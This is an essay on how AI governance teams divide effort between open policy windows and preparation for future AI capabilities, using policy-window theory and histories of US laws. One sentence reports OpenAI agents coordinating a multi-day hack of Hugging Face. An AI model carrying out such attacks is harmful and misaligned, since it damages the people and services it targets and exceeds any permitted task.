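# Dividing AI governance effort between today's policy windows and future capabilities

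## What is being divided, and why can one group not do both?

AI governance is the work of making and applying rules for artificial intelligence. Its products include laws, technical standards, government agencies and international agreements. The people who do it work in legislatures, ministries, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, defines the forward-looking part of the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect how people develop and use current and future AI systems. Anyone who does this work has to decide how far ahead to plan.

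A five-person policy team in Washington in December 2026 could spend the next year on a bill before Congress, such as one reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on developers of advanced AI. Or it could spend the year planning for a situation that does not exist yet, in which AI systems do most of the research needed to build their successors. The plan might cover what a government should be able to see inside a company at that point, who could order a halt, and which agency would employ the inspectors.

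The team has to divide its *governance effort*, which is the staff time, money, political capital and credibility it uses to shape rules and institutions for AI. A *policy window* is a limited period in which a government is unusually likely to adopt a new policy on a subject, an idea that owes most to the political scientist John Kingdon. *Window work* is effort aimed at a law or decision, such as the bill, that could pass in a window that is open now or has a known date. *Preparatory work*, such as the plans for automated research, produces something (a draft, a plan, an institution, trained people) for use when a later capability or window arrives.

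A *capability level* is what AI systems can do at a given time, described by tasks rather than by date, such as "AI systems do most AI research" rather than "the AI of 2028." *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a given capability level, and they are most useful as probabilities spread over years.

### AI and its rule-makers in late 2026

In mid-2025 the leading companies used their models mainly as research assistants. *The closing window for AI governance*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), described models that debugged code, helped design experiments and wrote software for testing other models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) described it as able to find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every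 major operating system and web browser. By September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentioned in passing an incident in which OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A team that treated AI-run hacking as a future problem in mid-2025 would have faced it as a current problem a little over a year later.

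Fast growth in inputs is behind this. Using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, CFG put the growth in computing power used for training at four to five times a year and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about three times, which multiply to 12 to 15 times a year. CFG calls the product an "effective capability gain", but the term is loose, because the figure measures what goes into training and does not mean that models become 12 times more useful every year. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading companies expected full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. That is a timeline for a stated capability level, though it comes without probabilities and from people with a stake in the outcome.

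AI rules come mainly from Congress, the US states and the European Union. Within the United States, the states have done the most. Congress has passed a narrow law against nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Dozens of AI bills were in the two chambers in September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, according to Saxena, but none had reached the House floor.

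Meanwhile, 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The timeline in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) includes the best-known state law on advanced models, California's SB 53 of September 2025, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in July 2025, but an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

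### How many people, and how much money

There is no reliable count of the people who work on AI governance in the sense used here. Informal tallies for 2025 put non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, law, advocacy and some forecasting, at roughly 500 full-time staff. These tallies are based on organisations' websites and on guesses about what share of each organisation to include. They overcount staff at university centres with broad programmes and miss scholars who never use the label "AI safety". The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) covers the privacy, legal and security staff who manage a company's own use of AI, and they do not belong in the total.

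Funding figures are somewhat better, but they do not separate out governance either. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers a dozen or so funders and all of AI safety, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The closest figure for policy comes from a recruitment notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, in which Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker on AI policy to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

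In many of these debates, a small team that wants to affect a bill faces a larger opposing side that can attend more meetings than it can. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found in federal disclosures that 3,570 lobbyists reported work on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings. Those lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the count isn't directly comparable to a number of full-time staff. Still, Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year.

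### Where the two uses compete

Fast-growing funding may not be enough to add a second team, because the funders themselves doubt that money is what the field lacks. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its own work, and Muehlhauser wrote that one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. He was writing a recruiting post, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, and a commenter replied with five organisations that could absorb another $10 million straight away. Muehlhauser answered that groups can have a funding gap for several reasons: some want other donors, some have uses for money that fall below the funder's bar, and some are waiting for an overstretched reviewer. The exchange weakens the claim that money has nowhere to go, but it does not show that the field has enough people.

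Expertise is scarce in the same way. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* records a growing number of requests for the research centre's expert input, from AI companies writing safety policies and government bodies writing public policy. The centre took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship that year, so the supply is growing. But committee staff who need a clause rewritten by the evening will not yet call a new fellow. A team of five may have one lawyer who can draft and one specialist who understands how companies train models, and the bill and the plan both need them.

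A bill comes with deadlines and a plan for a future capability usually has none, so work on the bill tends to come first. If an amendment appears on Tuesday and the vote is on Thursday, the team puts the plan aside. A team that intends to split its time evenly can easily spend most of the year on the bill without anyone having decided to.

Political capital, meaning the willingness of lawmakers and officials to do something because a particular group asks, is also limited. A congressional office that has just fought for an audit clause at the team's request may not want to hear next month that it should also hold hearings on a capability nobody has seen. Credibility is even harder to replace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group criticised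 as too weak against the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors of such a compromise will listen to a team that endorses it, but the critics, whose support a later and stricter plan would need, may stop listening. A team that warns loudly of a capability that then fails to appear will have less credibility in every later meeting. These losses are plausible and practitioners take them seriously, but nobody seems to have measured them.

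### Where they support each other

Some effort serves both purposes, because preparatory work can be used when a policy window opens. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, gives the example of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which followed the SolarWinds hack. The Act drew heavily on recommendations that a congressional commission had published nine months before the hack became public in 2020. The essay also offers a caution for outside groups, because in all three cases it cites, including this one, the law grew out of relationships inside government.

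Work on current policy also helps a team plan for more capable systems. A team that bargains over an audit clause learns which definitions companies will contest and which committee staff know the subject. Even if the bill fails, its text can be used again.

How much the work on a current bill can also serve a plan for future capabilities depends on the stage of the work. Maas divides the field into research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies who could act and what levers they have, and proposals for particular policies. A study of which agencies already have authority over AI developers helps with both the bill and the plan. But once a lawyer starts drafting clauses, the time spent on one text is no longer available for the other.

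In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would like to see three things happen at once: policy change within present political limits, proposals ready for a more worried government, and arguments that make such a government more likely. Whittlestone says this would be "a long shot for any one individual or organisation" and hopes that groups with similar goals will coordinate. A large funder can do some of this coordination among its own teams. Coefficient Giving, for example, has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

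A team of five can do the equivalent by knowing what other groups in the field are doing. Maas notes that groups need not agree on strategy as long as their efforts don't undercut one another, and that a mix of differing views may even be preferable. The best split for a single team then depends on what the rest of the field neglects, and it can be far more one-sided than the best split for the whole field.

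### Three questions that need separate answers

People who disagree about the split are often answering different questions: when a capability will arrive, when a law can pass, or how long today's work will stay useful. Some of the confusion comes from the word "window". In CFG's essay it means the time left before AI outruns the institutions that should govern it, which can only shrink. A policy window opens and closes with elections, committee agendas and public alarm, and it can reopen.

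Political interest in AI safety does not rise in step with AI capabilities. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025, as Whittlestone points out, the series had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Models improved over those fifteen months while official interest in their dangers fell. A forecast that some capability is near is therefore weak evidence that a law can pass soon, as is a receptive Congress for how near the capability is.

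Governance work also varies in how long it stays useful, depending on what it produces. CFG warns that AI-accelerated progress could make a governance framework obsolete within months of its implementation. The relationships with congressional staff that gabsherm recommends take years to build and can be useful years later, at least while the staff stay in their jobs.

A rough calculation shows why the answers have to be combined. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. Suppose AI systems will do most AI research two years from now, and a new law of similar scope would take as long to pass. A team that starts on such a law today would finish more than a year late even if its forecast was right. It would have done better to amend a bill already in motion or to write a plan that officials could use under existing powers. If the capability is instead eight years away, there would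 be ample time to pass the law, but a plan written in 2027 would go unused until late 2034 and much of it would probably have to be redone.

For this reason, the answer may be a schedule rather than a fixed percentage. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The team of five might spend most of January and February on its plans while the new Congress organises itself, move nearly everyone to a bill in the weeks when a committee takes it up, and then return to the plans with what it learned. Its time could still average out to an even split over the year, but splitting every week evenly would leave too few people on the bill while the committee considers it and too many on policy work in the quiet months.

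Some preparation also has to start early because it is slow. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so resources that reach them now are worth more than the same resources in two years. A team that expects to need a second technical drafter in 2028 has reason to start training one in 2027, even in a month when it could use those hours to work on the bill.

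## When do policy windows open, and does it pay to have a proposal ready?

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by Kingdon, set out his account of policy windows. In the late 1970s, Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, and asked them which subjects were getting attention and why. He found that solutions often came first and their backers then looked for a problem to attach them to, whereas in the textbook sequence a government notices a problem, compares solutions and picks one. Political scientists call his explanation the multiple streams theory. It treats problems, solutions and political conditions as three streams that mostly run separately. Policy changes when somebody joins them during a policy window, which seldom lasts long.

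### How a window opens and why it closes

The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to change. A condition can be bad for years without officials treating it as a problem. They start to do so when a statistic changes, when an existing programme visibly fails, or when a sudden event, such as a disaster or a striking demonstration, draws attention to it (a *focusing event*).

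In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices circulate, criticise and combine proposals, most of which disappear. Kingdon called this a "primeval soup". The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office. An election can change it overnight, even if nobody has learned anything new about the problem.

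A window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. Somebody then has to convince the people in charge that a particular proposal answers the problem worrying them, and that supporting it makes political sense now. Kingdon called this step coupling and the people who do it policy entrepreneurs. They can be senators, civil servants, lobbyists or professors, and they put years of work and their reputations into an idea. Much of that work happens before any window opens, when they write papers, testify at hearings and support bills they expect to fail, so that specialists and then politicians get used to the idea. Kingdon called this softening up.

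Coupling might go like this for a five-person team with an audit clause for AI developers. An AI agent causes a costly accident. The team's clause would have required an outside audit of such systems, and the committee's lawyers have already read it. The committee's chair has just won a tight race and wants a bill to sponsor. If the team can show that an audit would plausibly have caught the fault, the clause fits both the accident and the chair's need for a bill. If the clause covers only how companies train models, and the accident came from careless deployment, somebody else's proposal will fit better.

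Kingdon also asked why some proposals survive in the policy stream until a window opens. The survivors tend to be workable, meaning that someone has thought through how an agency would run them. A plan to put government inspectors inside AI companies would fail this test if it didn't specify who employs the inspectors. Surviving proposals also tend to fit the values of specialists and later of politicians, have a tolerable cost, and have backers who can expect the public to accept them.

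Windows close for several reasons. The people involved may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may have tried, failed and given up. The event may drop out of the news, or the official who cared may leave. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal while the attention lasts. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one result of managing an agenda badly is that windows close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

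### Windows with a known date

Some windows open on schedule, when a law expires and Congress has to renew it, a budget falls due, or an election brings in new people. The annual defence authorisation bill is a dependable example. Congress treats it as a bill that must pass, and members regularly add the substance of other bills to it, as Casas, Denny and Wilkerson explain in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Other windows open unexpectedly, after an airliner crash or a surprise election result. The balance between the two matters to a team dividing its effort, because it can schedule work around a renewal date but can prepare for a crash only by keeping a proposal ready.

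Kingdon believed that scheduled windows were common. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tried to measure how common they were in Canada. He counted how often members of the federal parliament mentioned each of six issues (acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment) each month from 1977 to 1992. He then sorted windows into four types, by what opens them and how closely they follow a fixed procedure, and looked for statistical evidence of each.

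| Type of window | What opens it | Howlett's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled event | Do mentions rise around budgets, elections, throne speeches (the government's programme for a session) and conferences of federal and provincial leaders? | Yes, for all six issues |
| Spillover | A related issue that already has attention | Do mentions of paired issues rise together? | Strongly for Native affairs and the constitution (correlation 0.52), weakly for acid rain and nuclear power (0.10), not for drugs and capital punishment |
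| Discretionary | A politician's decision to take up a current concern | Do mentions follow news coverage, crime or unemployment? | Clearly only for capital punishment, two months after news coverage (0.34); some sign for drugs and crime |
| Random | An unforeseen event or crisis | Do mentions lack any regular cycle? | No; all six series had cycles |

Mentions of the six issues combined also rose shortly before elections and again soon after. If Congress behaves similarly, mentions would rise in the months after the November 2026 midterms, but Canadian debates from the 1980s are weak evidence that it does.

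The links to scheduled events are real but small. Howlett treats correlations above 0.072 as significant, but that is only about one standard error for 192 months of data, and the usual cutoff would be about 0.14. At that cutoff, 8 of the 18 correlations between the issues and the budgets, speeches and conferences remain significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Drug abuse would no longer count as an issue with a routine link. The strongest of the 18 correlations, between debates on the constitution and conferences of first ministers (0.27), accounts for about 7% of the monthly variation, and those conferences were often about the constitution.

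The evidence against random windows is weaker. If a parliament breaks every summer, mentions of almost any issue will follow a regular pattern, and one disaster could open a window without disrupting that pattern in a sixteen-year series. Howlett accepted that random windows might exist for other issues.

Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, objected to Howlett's dataset, his use of statistics and his reading of the theories, and added that the theories themselves have empirical problems. One point in dispute was that the four types overlap, so a single episode can belong to more than one. In his *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka* (1999), Howlett answered that he had meant the types as regions on a spectrum and that some overlap was to be expected. This answer preserves the categories, but if the types shade into one another, the share of windows that counts as predictable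 depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries.

Another limitation is that Howlett counted mentions in debates, while a governance team needs to know when laws pass. A mention shows that a subject has reached the agenda, but a parliament can discuss acid rain repeatedly without passing a law on it.

Few researchers have tested the theory even this strictly. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016), Cairney and Jones surveyed the literature broadly, read representative studies closely, and found that many authors use the theory to narrate a case without connecting the result to wider theory. Cairney has since written that most scholars describe the approach superficially and that its flexible metaphor is a weakness. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite Kingdon's book or later chapters on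 the theory, but only 334 with abstracts indicating that they apply it. The theory is therefore a good list of things to check before a campaign, but it has no record as a way of forecasting when a window will open.

### Windows that open after a disaster

Kingdon defined "focusing event" loosely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition from the political scientist Thomas Birkland: a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter.

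Many crises do not open a policy window. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings attract intense attention and seldom change the law. When a subject has organised opponents, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods which found that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates. Even when a law follows, it may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

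Slow crises don't fit the definition of a focusing event well. COVID-19 took over the congressional agenda, but DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm unfolded over a long period. They add that case numbers that rise fast enough, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, can have much the same effect as a sudden shock. AI may open policy windows in this way. Specialists usually see a new capability in test results before the public encounters it, so there may be no single alarming event, but a steep series of results could still put AI on the agenda.

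Crises also differ in how much lasting change they bring. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025), in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, introduce 14 articles on the question in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. They say the amount of change depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives, and that many crises end in fragmented or symbolic measures. In one of the articles, Casey and Maley examine Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly. They argue that unless an organisation's leaders confront and explain what went wrong, the window for reform closes quickly and the old routines return.

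A crisis can even make new policy harder. Bevan and Greene, in the same collection, found that the British government's output of secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws) fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the 2015 election and the Brexit crisis that followed. Shpaizman and Gilad studied more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings and found that prime ministers rarely changed the agenda at the last minute during a national crisis, because coalition partners had already bargained over it. A team that counts on an AI accident to get its plan adopted should expect the accident to compete for attention with whatever else the government is handling.

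There is some evidence about which AI events officials notice. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and recorded the events they cited. Nearly 96% of the events concerned technical advances, industry adoption, military and geopolitical rivalry and similar matters. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although newspapers had by then covered fatal self-driving car crashes and biased facial recognition.

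Schiff coded the documents alone, left out Congress, and defined "event" broadly enough to include a program winning a board game. The documents also predate the public arrival of chatbots. Within these limits, the result suggests that a demonstration by a rival country or a startling technical result could move the executive branch more readily than an injury to members of the public, so a team that prepares only for the aftermath of a disaster may be preparing for the wrong kind of event.

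### Three laws that had a head start

People who argue for having proposals ready often point to laws that passed quickly after a shock but had a long history. The American drug law of 1962 is among the clearest examples. In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry's prices. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after a few years and prove that new drugs worked. Since 1938, the law had required them to show only that new drugs were safe. By the early summer of 1962, a Senate committee had gutted the bill.

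In July the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress revived and strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

The law tightened safety reviews, but its most important provision, which is still in force, required proof that drugs were effective. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide. The problem with thalidomide was safety, and a reviewer working under the old safety law had already stopped it. The requirement passed because Kefauver's staff had drafted it for another purpose and it was ready when Congress wanted to act. His patent provisions were closer to his original aim, but they did not survive. The pharmaceutical industry opposed them strongly, and the thalidomide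 scandal gave nobody a new reason to vote for them.

The consumer finance agency had a shorter history. In a magazine essay in the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal commission that would check mortgages and credit cards for safety, as an existing commission does for toasters. The mortgage market was already in trouble, but Lehman Brothers would not collapse for another year. The Treasury included a version of the idea in its June 2009 reform plan, and in July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress housed it within the Federal Reserve, gave it a single director instead of a commission, and exempted most car dealers from its authority.

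Warren's 2007 essay contained an argument and a comparison that anyone could repeat, but no statutory text. Officials and congressional staff drafted the legislation two years later, when the window was already open. By then Warren was in Washington leading the panel that oversaw the bank rescue for Congress, which gave her far better access than an outside professor would have had. The case shows that an idea can be ready without a finished bill, but it offers little support for publishing a paper and then waiting.

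The USA PATRIOT Act became law on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It runs to well over a hundred pages and covers surveillance, immigration, money laundering and other subjects. The Justice Department had wanted several of the surveillance powers for years but failed to get them from Congress. Much of the money laundering section came from bills that had stalled before the attacks. The administration was able to send Congress a draft just over a week after September 11.

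Members had little time to read the final text and were uneasy about it, so Congress set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which created a policy window with a known date. Congress made most of them permanent in early 2006. For anyone who thinks of preparation as a public good, the case is also a reminder that people with a draft ready have an advantage even if the draft is unwise.

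### How much of a law exists beforehand

Tracing every section of a whole law is a stronger test of a theory than finding a few laws that fit it. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, traced the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010, this way. They split all 11,081 bills of the 2009–2010 Congress into roughly 120,000 sections and compared them using an algorithm that biologists developed to align genetic sequences. The algorithm starts from a shared run of ten words and extends the match in both directions, allowing small edits, until the texts diverge too far.

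Because bills share much standard legal language, the researchers also had people read 3,400 matches and judge whether each contained the same policy idea. They used these judgments to set a threshold and train a filter for boilerplate. In validation, the method found 97% of the real matches, but only 65% of the matches it accepted were real. The researchers then improved the filter.

Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched a section of some earlier bill. The matches came from 204 bills, only four of which became law on their own. This count overstates how much was prepared in advance, because the biggest sources were drafts that congressional committees had written for the same reform a few months earlier. The better estimate of how much was ready before the main drafting was complete is the 124 sections (29%) that matched bills published before the first committee draft appeared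 in September 2009.

Some of those sections came from proposals that lawmakers had pursued for years. The Affordable Care Act's rules on nursing home transparency match a bill by Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had worked on the subject since he chaired the Senate's committee on aging in the late 1990s. No Republican voted for the act, so Grassley's proposal became law in a bill he opposed. A requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time came from two identical bills, one of them sponsored by Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had pursued the issue over several Congresses.

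The method cannot prove that an earlier bill caused a later clause, as Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge. Two offices may have copied the same lobby group's draft. But the pattern goes beyond health care. In a later study of two decades of lawmaking, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson found that about half of the bills that become law do so as "hitchhikers", complete bills that a sponsor or committee inserts into another bill. About 300 of the roughly 10,000 bills in a typical Congress pass under their own names.

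An AI proposal may not need a policy window of its own. Unlike a comprehensive framework, a short, self-contained clause can be added to a defence or spending bill. Legislators short of time also have reason to accept text somebody else has written. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* describes how Americans United for Life promoted model bills restricting abortion coverage to state legislatures shortly after the Affordable Care Act passed. The group had little say over the federal law, but it had text to offer when the law gave the states something to decide.

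A bill's record covers a few years at most, but the idea behind it can be much older. *Political Innovation in America* (Polsby, 1985) traced eight federal initiatives to their origins and divided them into "acute" innovations, which went from idea to execution quickly, and "incubated" ones, which outsiders developed over years of research and dispute. Kirkus's review of the book lists the Truman Doctrine and civilian control of atomic energy as acute, and Medicare and the Peace Corps as incubated. Medicare, for example, began with President Truman's call for national health insurance in 1945, which failed. His advisers then narrowed the proposal to hospital insurance for the elderly. Supporters introduced versions of it in Congress from the 1950s, and it passed in 1965, after a landslide election had changed the makeup of Congress.

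The Truman Doctrine suggests that preparation isn't always essential. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. Truman asked Congress for aid to both countries about three weeks later and had it by the end of May. According to Polsby, this speed is possible when the idea comes from people close to the responsible agencies, when they largely agree, and when they are considering few alternatives. AI governance in 2026 meets none of these conditions very well, so it looks more like Medicare than the Truman Doctrine. Polsby drew his types from only eight cases, though, and the Kirkus reviewer complained that they seldom go beyond those cases.

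The line between the acute and incubated types is also blurry. Galston and McElvein, in *Institutional innovation*, class the Environmental Protection Agency as incubated and the Department of Homeland Security as acute, because the government created the department in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. But a national commission had recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, months before the attacks, in a report that attracted little notice at the time.

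### The proposals that never found a window

All of this evidence comes from laws that passed, and histories of great legislation leave out forgotten drafts. The evidence therefore shows that successful laws usually have forerunners, but not whether forerunners usually succeed, which is what people preparing a proposal need to know.

Wilkerson and colleagues found that 779 of the 11,081 bills introduced in the 2009–2010 Congress shared a policy idea with a law enacted later in the same Congress. This suggests that only about 7% of bills were visibly forerunners of any law, even though 72% of the sections in the Affordable Care Act had a forerunner.

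The 7% figure underestimates a serious team's chances. The researchers left out subjects such as tariffs and public lands, where bills follow a standard format, and they could not detect ideas that succeeded in a later Congress. Many members also introduce bills to please constituents, without expecting them to pass. Even if the true rate for well-prepared proposals were four times as high, most would still fail.

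A proposal can fail even if it is ready when attention arrives. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, offered an amendment to extend background checks on gun buyers. Public opinion strongly favoured the idea. In April 2013 the amendment received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number it needed. It lacked enough support in the politics stream, and further drafting would not have changed that.

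To test fairly whether preparation helps, researchers would need to list the proposals in circulation before an event, find similar events for which nobody had prepared, and compare what governments did. Evidence from successful laws can't supply the unprepared cases, but it does support the narrower claim that Congress relies heavily on existing text when it moves fast, so a group without any text is unlikely to shape the details. For a team of five, this is a reason to have one or two sound drafts, but a much weaker reason to write twenty, since *Policy Innovation* (2000), a study of US science and technology policy in the 1980s, observes that most American policy innovations are marginal adaptations of existing ideas.

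### Can a proposal open a window?

In Kingdon's theory, having a proposal ready can also help open a policy window. Politicians dislike drawing attention to problems they cannot fix, so an attractive solution makes them more willing to take up a problem.

The car safety law of 1966 is an example. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson describe how Senator Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, looked for an issue to champion after a difficult re-election campaign in 1962. Abraham Ribicoff, a junior member of the committee, had introduced a bill to strengthen federal authority over vehicle safety. It had 12 co-sponsors in the Senate and was making no progress. Early in 1966 Magnuson introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and got it passed.

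Magnuson was already looking for a cause and might have chosen a different one without the Ribicoff bill, so the bill probably helped to create the opportunity. It could not have done so alone, because it had sat in committee until Magnuson, the chairman, wanted it, and public concern about unsafe cars was growing at the time for other reasons.

Similarly, in the AI documents Schiff studied, worries that seemed to have a technical remedy, such as privacy, led to concrete proposals more often than worries about inequality, which had no such remedy and could conflict with promoting innovation. Schiff offers this as a preliminary explanation. If it is right, one way to get the government to take a future AI capability seriously is to show officials something specific and affordable they could do about it.

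A team that believes this would show its draft to the staff of committee chairs now instead of waiting for a disaster. It would write the draft so that a member could introduce it under their own name, and it would accept that opponents will see the text early and have time to organise against it. It would also have to give up most of the credit, as Ribicoff did when the law passed as Magnuson's bill.

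## What does it cost to legislate too early, or too late?

The value of winning a vote depends on what would have happened after a loss. Suppose Congress passes an audit clause for AI developers in 2027. If a similar clause would have passed in 2032 anyway, the win gains five years of audits. If Congress would instead have lost interest in the subject, the win could gain decades of them. Likewise, a badly written clause could do damage for five years or for fifty. Charities that estimate the value of policy campaigns have often assumed a gain of about five years, mostly because they had no better estimate.

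### What happens after a close vote

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, sought a better estimate by tracking more than 800 US state policies that were the subject of close referendums since 1900. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

Freitas-Groff used close votes because comparing all winners and losers would mislead. Popular proposals are more likely to pass and also more likely to survive, so winners would look durable even if the vote itself made no difference. But a proposal that got 50.5% of the vote is, on average, about as popular as one that got 49.5%, and rain on election day could have decided whether it passed. If the two groups still differ decades later, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. He took referendums within 2.5 percentage points of the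 threshold for passage and checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed at a later attempt in the first few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped closing. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found the same early retries in votes on land conservation. Towns where a referendum narrowly failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums.

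Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. Interest in a subject is unusually high around the vote, then returns to normal, so few people work to repeal the policy if it passed or to revive it if it failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies created their own supporters. Policies that affected more people directly, or had more news coverage beforehand, persisted less, which fits his explanation.

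This may not fully apply to AI law. Freitas-Groff's explanation implies that an AI law should be less secure than a typical referendum result, because public attention to AI is unlikely to fade soon. Legislators can also bargain over a text, while voters can only accept or reject it. He found broadly similar persistence in a smaller sample of congressional legislation, but failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. He also measured whether a policy was in force, not whether it still had any effect, and a rule can stay in force long after the technology it describes has gone.

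The first few years, when the gap between winners and losers is widest, matter more to AI governance than the hundred-year figure. A law that fails in 2027 and passes in 2035 doesn't help a team that expects a dangerous capability in three years. The team should also assume that any federal law passed in 2027 will still be in force in 2035, with most of its faults.

### A weak law that lasted forty years

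The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs industrial chemicals in the United States. *Three Years After—Where Does Implementation of the Lautenberg Act Stand?* (McLean, 2020) traces it to a 1971 White House report, which argued that the government should learn about dangerous chemicals before they did widespread damage. The aim was *anticipatory regulation*, meaning rules adopted before the technology or harm they address exists at scale. Industry and environmental groups both objected to the bill, and it stalled for years. Congress agreed on compromises as it was adjourning in an election year, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*.

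The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broad powers but made them hard to use. The agency could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose a risk, which it often could not do without the test. *Chemical Regulation*, testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists this among the act's main problems. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce, according to a GAO count reported by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005).

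Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to weigh costs against benefits before restricting a chemical already on the market, and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would work. It spent ten years on an asbestos rule and banned most uses in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down nearly all of the ban because the agency had compared it only with doing nothing, and not with options in between such as warning labels. According to McLean, the EPA did not issue another final rule restricting an existing chemical under that part of the act until 2019.

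GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) had already attributed the EPA's slow progress to high legal standards 22 years before Congress reformed the law in 2016. By then, states and foreign governments had expanded their own rules, and the chemical industry had joined environmental groups in asking for reform, as the Pace Law Library explains. The House passed the bill 403 to 12. The new law required the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and set deadlines for reviews.

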